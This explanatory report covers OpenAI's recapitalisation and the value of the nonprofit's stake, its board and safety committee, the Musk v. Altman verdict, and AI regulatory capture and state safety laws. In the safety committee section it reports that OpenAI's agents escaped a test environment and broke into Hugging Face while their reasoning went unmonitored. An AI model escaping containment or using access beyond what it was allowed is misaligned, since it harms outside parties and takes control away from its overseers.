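| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

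The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have received from an extraordinary success in exchange for a share of any success. Whether this was a good trade depends on how likely the extraordinary success was. If OpenAI pays out $0.5 trillion, the new claim is worth $0.13 trillion and the old claim is worth nothing. If it pays out $5 trillion, the new claim is worth $1.3 trillion and the old claim is worth $4 trillion. Assuming these are the only two outcomes, the old claim is worth more on average if the chance of the $5 trillion payout is above about 5%.

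A charity might reasonably prefer the new claim even if the old one were somewhat more likely to pay out. It can sell shares and spend the money now, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Taylor emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrived.

The result depends heavily on C. The caps reported in 2023 added up to about $242 billion, and with that C the old and new claims would be worth the same at a V of only $327 billion. But if every cap had risen by 20% a year, as The Economist's report of a rule change might imply, a C of $1 trillion would have grown to $6.2 trillion after ten years. The old claim would then have paid nothing at a V of $5 trillion, and would have been worth more than the new one only above about $8.4 trillion.

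### What the calculation leaves out

The simplified rule understates what the nonprofit had before the recapitalisation. Besides the right to profits above the caps, it held its own capped stake, received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the company. Reports from 2023 put its equity at about 2%. So the nonprofit would probably have received something even if V never reached C, and under the reported order of payments it might have collected more before all the other investors had reached their caps.

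Dilution reduces both claims. With a 22.3% stake, the Foundation would receive about $1.1 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion from a V of $5 trillion. Under the old rules, new investors would have added capped claims, which would have increased C.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price then, the more shares it gets. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at $5 trillion or more, so the warrant would add nothing to the figures in the table. If OpenAI grows far beyond that, the warrant might restore part of the nonprofit's old claim, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it could provide. To match the old claim at $5 trillion, the Foundation would have needed 80% of the company. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern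 that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, when its safety committee might need to slow the company down.

Most importantly, the table compares the two claims at the same V, while OpenAI argues that the new structure makes V larger. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim would have paid $1.3 trillion at a V of $2.3 trillion, and the new stake is worth the same amount at a V of $5 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gained from the exchange if OpenAI could have reached only $2 trillion with the caps but could reach $5 trillion without them. Nobody outside the company can test this properly, because OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the terms of the warrant.

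### The first year: two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalisation closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap would keep the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". But the Foundation's main power is to replace PBC directors who neglect the mission, and the shared directors would have been judging their own conduct. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power would do little except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

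The agreements require shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more shared directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, to the Foundation's board alone. His appointment brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of eleven.

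OpenAI appointed Christiano with seven weeks left to meet the requirement, though the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the first anniversary of the deal, says it was met "at the last minute". He satisfies Delaware's version, although a literal reading of the word "current" might exclude him because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. As an outsider with expertise in safety, he is also closer to what Not For Private Gain had asked for than a director moved from one board to the other would have been.

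The law and the agreement require the Foundation's directors to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, but the PBC's directors have to do so only on safety and security. The critics are therefore only partly right when they write that OpenAI must put its mission ahead of profit.

### The safety committee's record

In May 2026 Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that the Foundation uses its powers, although OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

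A more serious challenge came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of OpenAI's technical report, staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during the tests involved, and it took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

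The SSC's remit covers development as well as release, so it includes decisions about how to test and contain an unreleased model. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation and promised new safeguards and a revised safety policy. The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. If the committee did not know, the incident is stronger evidence about the information it receives than about its willingness to act.

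The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. At the 2026 trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but no clause mentions committee staff. However, the PBC must supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The Foundation could therefore demand full-time safety staff.

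### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

OpenAI's legal purpose did not change in the restructuring, although the *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a Fortune article from February 2026, accuses it of quietly dropping safety from its mission. The open letter of April 2025, written six months before the deal, quotes the purpose from OpenAI's founding documents as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety. OpenAI says it adopted that wording around the time it created the capped-profit company. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rated it compliant on this point in September 2026. Any change must therefore have been to other descriptions of the mission. The Charter, which includes commitments on safety, is still on OpenAI's website.

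OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, according to its critics' own fuller account. The recapitalisation was only one year old, so the critics are also wrong to say that all four closures came after it. The loss of four teams is still a reason for concern about how much safety work reaches the committee.

OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission was due by late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked that the report include the SSC's decisions and the exact meaning of "safety and security". Without that definition, outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee is entitled to approve.

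### The delayed share offering

OpenAI had expected to sell shares to the public for the first time in 2026. In June, advisers were considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks had become volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Altman was also reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026).

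In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026 and gave a different reason. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether it was easier to talk about fears for the future than about present concerns. Altman may have meant what he said, since the Hugging Face incident had happened in the meantime, but OpenAI was considering the delay before it disclosed the incident.

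Meanwhile, OpenAI has been seeking private money. In October it lowered its target valuation for a funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round as a bridge to the public offering. OpenAI then cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it had not completed the round at the start of December and expected to list in the first half of 2027. Raising $20 billion at the lower valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point.

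A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the SSC's contractual rights will survive it. Reducing the rights of the Class N shares would require the Foundation's consent and three weeks' notice to California. Nine of the eleven directors who would vote on that consent also sit on the board of the company seeking the listing.

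## Who can enforce a charitable purpose: attorneys general, donors and Musk v. Altman

The OpenAI nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the public, but those duties have little effect unless someone can sue when the directors break them. The law gives that right to very few people. Elon Musk claimed it as a donor, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

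### Attorneys general and directors

State attorneys general have the widest power to sue. They act for the public, so they do not have to show that a charity has harmed them personally. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation, and California's does because it operates in California. In Musk's case, OpenAI argued that California's law on who may sue did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had its main office there.

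Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed some of a college's trustees to sue the others. The court saw practical problems in relying on one public official. It wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it was less worried about lawsuits from trustees than from the general public, because trustees are few and already manage the charity's affairs.

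A charity's directors can therefore sue their colleagues, and they often know more about a breach than any outsider. But they may lose that right when they leave the board. Gonzalez Rogers noted that Musk, who had left OpenAI years earlier, could sue only if he had some interest in its assets. The same would presumably apply to Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their seats after trying to dismiss Sam Altman. The nine Foundation directors who also sit on the business's board could be on both sides of a lawsuit over how the business treats the mission.

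### Why the public usually cannot sue

OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, one might demand cheaper models and another might demand that it stop building models. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show that the defendant has injured them in particular, and they leave grievances that everyone shares to elected politicians. A user who thinks OpenAI puts profit before safety has no case on that ground alone, but may sue over an injury caused by one of its products.

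The PBC's stockholders have a separate right to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. To use it they need 2% of the shares, which was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation. Only the largest investors could reach that threshold alone, though a stock market listing would lower it to $2 million. The Foundation has the best reason of any stockholder to complain of too much attention to profit. It owns far more than 2%, but it could replace the directors more easily than it could sue them.

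### Donors who attach conditions

Donors who give for a charity's general purposes usually have no more right to sue than anyone else, but those who give for a specific purpose may be able to enforce it. In 2005 a California appeals court considered a donation for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had set conditions for the post, and if Los Angeles did not meet them, the money was to go to another of the university's medical schools. When the donor complained that the university had not appointed anyone qualified, the university replied that only the attorney general could sue. The court let the donor's case go ahead.

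The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law by legal scholars that judges often follow, has moved in the same direction. The 1959 edition did not let the person who had created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition does. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and held that Musk could sue. It did not matter to her that his money had reached OpenAI through other charities and donor-advised funds, since he had recommended the donations and the funds had followed his advice. An appeals court could still disagree with her on either point.

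### From the first lawsuit to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case and filed another in federal court on 5 August. His AI company xAI later joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft became a defendant alongside Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. In November Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company before the trial.

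At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust", as Fortune (2025) reports.

She refused the injunction on 4 March because it was a "toss-up" whether the donations had created a charitable trust. If they had, she thought it fair to preserve OpenAI's structure until a prompt trial, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Local News Matters reports that she also saw "significant and irreparable harm" in using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion. She offered a trial that autumn, but it did not begin until April 2026.

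Commentators disagreed about whether the judge doubted Musk's right to sue. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, thought she was uncertain about it and saw an opening for the attorneys general, whose right was clear. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post by a writer who is not a lawyer, points to a footnote in which the judge had accepted Musk's right to sue. Her January 2026 order confirmed the post's reading. But Lovely was right that the attorneys general were better placed, because they could enforce the charity's general purpose without proving that Musk had attached any conditions to his money.

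In February 2025, while the judge was considering the injunction, Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. The bid was awkward for a plaintiff who objected to private gain from those assets, but it also made it harder for OpenAI to justify a low price for them. A month earlier, the press had reported that the nonprofit would get a stake worth less than a third of Musk's offer. The final stake was worth more than his offer, though OpenAI's rising valuation and pressure from the attorneys general may explain much of the increase. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the judge called the trial testimony about the bid a "waste of time".

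In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their views. In a brief filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew about agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Having worked at OpenAI did not give them a right to sue, so they could only offer arguments and information to the court, or ask the attorneys general to act.

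OpenAI countersued the same month, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case. Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases and left the countersuit and most of the competition claims for the second.

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began. He continued to accuse Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping benefits they were not entitled to. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and to give any damages to its charity.

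### Did the donations create a charitable trust?

Under the rules Gonzalez Rogers applied, a donation for a hospital's general purposes creates no trust, but a donation to support its medical research does. OpenAI said that Musk had only supported its general work, while Musk relied on his conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source.

Musk's best evidence was the founders' original plan for a foundation to own the technology and the assurances he received in 2017. OpenAI's founding certificate also ruled out private gain. Yet after creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI moved the nonprofit's staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

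OpenAI's best argument was that Musk had never put his conditions in a contract or gift agreement. Its 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and he had accepted that he would not control the money once he gave it to the donor-advised funds. He had also been willing to consider a for-profit in 2017, provided he ran it. OpenAI's lawyers added that OpenAI was still a nonprofit with a mission.

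Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can create a trust even by asking a charity to do what it already intends. Even so, Musk's claim about open source looks weak, because he agreed in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open. His claim about the nonprofit is stronger but ambiguous, since a charity can own a business and still be a charity. To win, he would probably have had to show that his condition limited how large and independent that business could become.

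### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury in Oakland was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so his breach of trust claim was too late if he should have known of the wrong by August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was too late if he should have known by August 2022.

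Musk testified that his understanding of what was happening developed in three phases, the last of which began around 2022 (The Ringer, 2026). His side also argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 removed the profit caps.

Microsoft's return was still capped after that investment. The January 2026 order lists limits of $20 billion on the return from its 2019 investment, $12 billion on the 2021 investment and $60 billion on the 2023 investment, which total the $92 billion that Fortune had reported. The $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years. Musk's stronger argument was that the caps were too high to mean much. There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high they were.

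But Altman had sent Musk a draft of the capped-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either. After the announcement, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, eleven months before the earlier cut-off date, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That makes it hard to believe that he had no reason to suspect a breach until 2023.

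The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust had existed or whether anyone had breached it.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, claimed the jury had found that Musk told "stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That overstates the verdict, because the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he should have known, and the verdict form did not require them to decide anything else.

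The verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies that had begun that morning. Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI, and his expert had attributed $134 billion of its value, about 3,500 times that amount, to those donations.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the decision would create "a precedent to loot charities", The American Bazaar reports. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May. No ruling on it had been reported by early December 2026.

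Musk may find it difficult to win on appeal. Gonzalez Rogers said the timing was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn such findings. Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, he would probably still need another trial to prove that OpenAI had breached a trust.

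Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law were still pending in July, when the judge issued an order that could lead to a hearing on them, although she had been sceptical (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Federal courts normally allow an appeal only when the whole case is over, unless the judge permits an earlier one, so these claims could delay the appeal over the charity.

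### A competitor as the charity's enforcer

Savitt told the jury that Musk was trying to harm a competitor. Musk did have a great deal to gain, because undoing OpenAI's restructuring would have helped his company xAI even if all the damages had gone to the charity. Under cross-examination, Musk said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own.

A bad motive affects how far the public can rely on the person making a complaint, even though it does not make the complaint false. Musk could decide which claims to pursue, when to sue and whether to settle, and what suited xAI might not have suited OpenAI's beneficiaries. An attorney general may also have political motives, but has a legal duty to represent those beneficiaries.

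Without a rich and motivated plaintiff like Musk, there might have been no trial. Few donors could pay for a case like this, and Reid Hoffman, another large donor, had become an investor in the for-profit. The case also made public Brockman's private notes, Microsoft's internal emails and sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal. Much of this evidence would probably have stayed private otherwise.

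Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Timing is a large part of the difficulty, because OpenAI changed in stages over six years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control. One who waited until that control was in doubt risked missing the deadline to sue. Gonzalez Rogers' rulings on who may sue would help a future donor who attached written conditions to a gift, though they do not bind other courts.

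The attorneys general obtained their conditions on the recapitalisation seven months before the verdict, without a trial. Musk's lawsuit may have helped them. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control two months after Gonzalez Rogers warned about the harm of such conversions. However, OpenAI attributed the decision to its talks with the attorneys general and civic leaders.

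## How developers influence regulation, and whether this shuts out competitors

OpenAI and its rivals try to shape the laws that govern their industry. Some critics accuse them of asking for strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and others accuse them of blocking rules that the public needs. Either would be regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its rules or regulators towards its own interests and away from the public's. Of the two, only strict rules could keep competitors out.

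### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence gains more by asking the government for limits on entry than for cash, because cash would attract new firms to share the money. One of Stigler's examples was the US airline regulator, which had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

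Industries also ask for limits on substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s American states restricted the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Stigler found that states set stricter limits where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks.

He also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%.

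Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used that phrase in it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket says that he overstated his case. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, in which even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition, because large firms bear the costs more easily. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view. His examples are the tests that new drugs must pass and the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many small banks to close. Peltzman's version fits AI better, since a safety law could reduce a real danger and also help the largest developers.

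Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such laws find support. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it brings them customers. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government, Yandle had been surprised to meet companies that feared he might get rid of the expensive ones. His theory helps identify who profits from a rule, but the fact that someone profits does not show that the moral case for the rule is wrong.

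### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. When a rule makes each unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, they produce less and the price goes up. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the increase in price is:

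price increase = increase in rivals' unit cost × (1 − s)a ÷ [(1 − s)a + b]

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, a is the percentage change in rivals' output when the price changes by 1%, and b is the percentage change in customers' demand for the same price change. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market and both a and b are 1. The fraction is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29, so a rule that adds $1 to the rivals' unit cost raises the price by about 29 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than that per unit. It can profit at once, whereas a company that sells below cost to drive out rivals has to lose money first.

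Many safety rules cost about the same however much a company sells, so they add to its fixed costs. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) shows that a well-placed firm can profit from such a rule even if it raises every firm's fixed costs equally, because fewer firms remain in the market.

In the earlier example of training costs, four equal developers each paid $1 billion for training and earned $2 a unit towards that cost, so they just broke even in a market of 2 billion units. A rule that cost each of them $10 million would force one to leave. If prices stayed the same, the other three would each make a profit of about $323 million. The effect is this large only because the four were only just breaking even. With slightly more demand, all four could have paid for the rule and stayed.

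Evidence from other industries suggests that regulation can favour large firms. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to estimate the cost of complying with American regulations from 1970 to 2018. When these costs went up, small firms' sales, employment and profits fell, while those of large firms rose.

### A compliance cost of $10 million

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for staff, tests and paperwork. A developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance. One with revenue of $50 million spends 20%, which may be more than its profit.

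If the law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, the smaller developer pays nothing and the gap disappears. Companies just above the threshold then bear the heaviest burden, at 2% of revenue. A company that grew from $495 million to $505 million would spend all of its additional revenue on compliance, though a fast-growing AI company would soon be well past that point.

Two state laws set a threshold of $500 million. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The table summarises the main duties in California, based on the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The 10^26 operations are the calculations a developer performs to train a model and later modify it.

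| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | None as a frontier developer |
| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue over $500 million | The same, and also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report to the state on risks from models used internally |

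California includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by using a small subsidiary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that these duties apply to five to eight companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, would have been well below the revenue threshold.

For a new frontier developer, a $10 million compliance cost is small compared with the other costs of entry. If training costs $1 billion, compliance adds 1%. In the earlier example, the law would raise the leader's average cost from $2.00 to $2.01, and that of a rival with a tenth of the sales from $11.00 to $11.10. The gap between them would be $9.09, of which $9.00 existed before the law.

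The exemption has a disadvantage for safety, because it exempts a start-up with no revenue even if investors have given it billions of dollars. The original RAISE Act would have covered such a company. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The exemption may not last, either. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If the threshold stays at 10^26, more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

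### How developers influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

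Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told officials that regulation would help China win a race in AI, for instance, or offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. Direct advocacy, from private meetings to dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics through funding and access to computers came up in 10. In nine, interviewees described companies withholding or selecting information. The prestige of technology executives came up in seven interviews, and the media also came up in seven.

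The method records what experts believed, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. Lobbying figures support the experts on one point, since industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought regulatory barriers to entry did not matter in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". Another thought developers had no reason to seek such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. Recent revenue has made that argument out of date.

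Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it causes a policy that harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy met this test in 2024, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), take a much harsher view and call regulatory capture an emergency. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, officials who own shares in AI companies, and disregard for existing laws. The most common argument from companies and politicians, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

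These counts measure what journalists reported, and 25 of the articles were chosen because they were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any of this activity changed a law.

Companies can also send written comments to federal agencies that are considering new rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length.

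Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. But they counted citations rather than measuring effects on the final rules, and a company that can meet senior officials in private may be able to influence those rules without many citations.

### From Altman's licences to California's safety laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. But a licence requirement can be a higher barrier than a $10 million cost, because a regulator can delay or refuse a licence however rich the applicant is. OpenAI already had GPT-4, and its competitors might have needed a licence to catch up, although OpenAI would also have needed one for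 its next model.

Congress did not create the agency, so nobody bore the cost. Altman's support for regulation also had limits. Nine days after the hearing, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's AI rules were too demanding (cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Altman soon said that the company had no plans to leave. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous".

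California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first big test in a state legislature. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to adopt safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

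Some start-ups and investors opposed the bill as well, even though few start-ups would have come near its threshold. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, and they feared that Meta and other developers would stop releasing these models if the law held developers responsible for what other people did with them. An exemption for small firms does not help if the law discourages large firms from releasing the models that small firms use. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

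Wiener returned with SB 53, which concentrated on transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the bill, like SB 1047, was aimed only at large developers of frontier models. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. The final law granted a small part of OpenAI's request by allowing California to accept federal incident-reporting standards that are at least as strict as its own.

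Companies with revenue above $500 million bear most of the cost of SB 53. That cost is probably modest, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. SB 53 partly fits this description, but it forces only competitors with very large revenue to match those practices.

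### New York, political money and federal pre-emption

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the original RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but said it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

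Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in 2026, so it earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The lower penalties benefit large developers financially and weaken the deterrent that protects the public. The amendment also replaced the threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, which freed well-funded newcomers from the heavier duties.

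The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, became a target of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The committee started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Birhane and colleagues also name Mark Zuckerberg as a founder, but his company, Meta, set up its own committees. Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

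Nobody can trace a particular clause in a law to this money, but it can influence legislators even when they don't lose an election. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz promised to fund like-minded candidates. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials had interpreted this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Many companies and investors have also asked for federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed it.

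On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by himself, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier AI.

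Federal pre-emption of state laws could help small companies. If each of the fifty states passed a law that cost $1 million to follow, the company with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it on compliance. The three frontier laws add little to this problem because they have much in common and spare small developers most of the cost. If the federal government blocked them without passing similar protections, the largest developers would save the most on compliance and the public would bear the risk.

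### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

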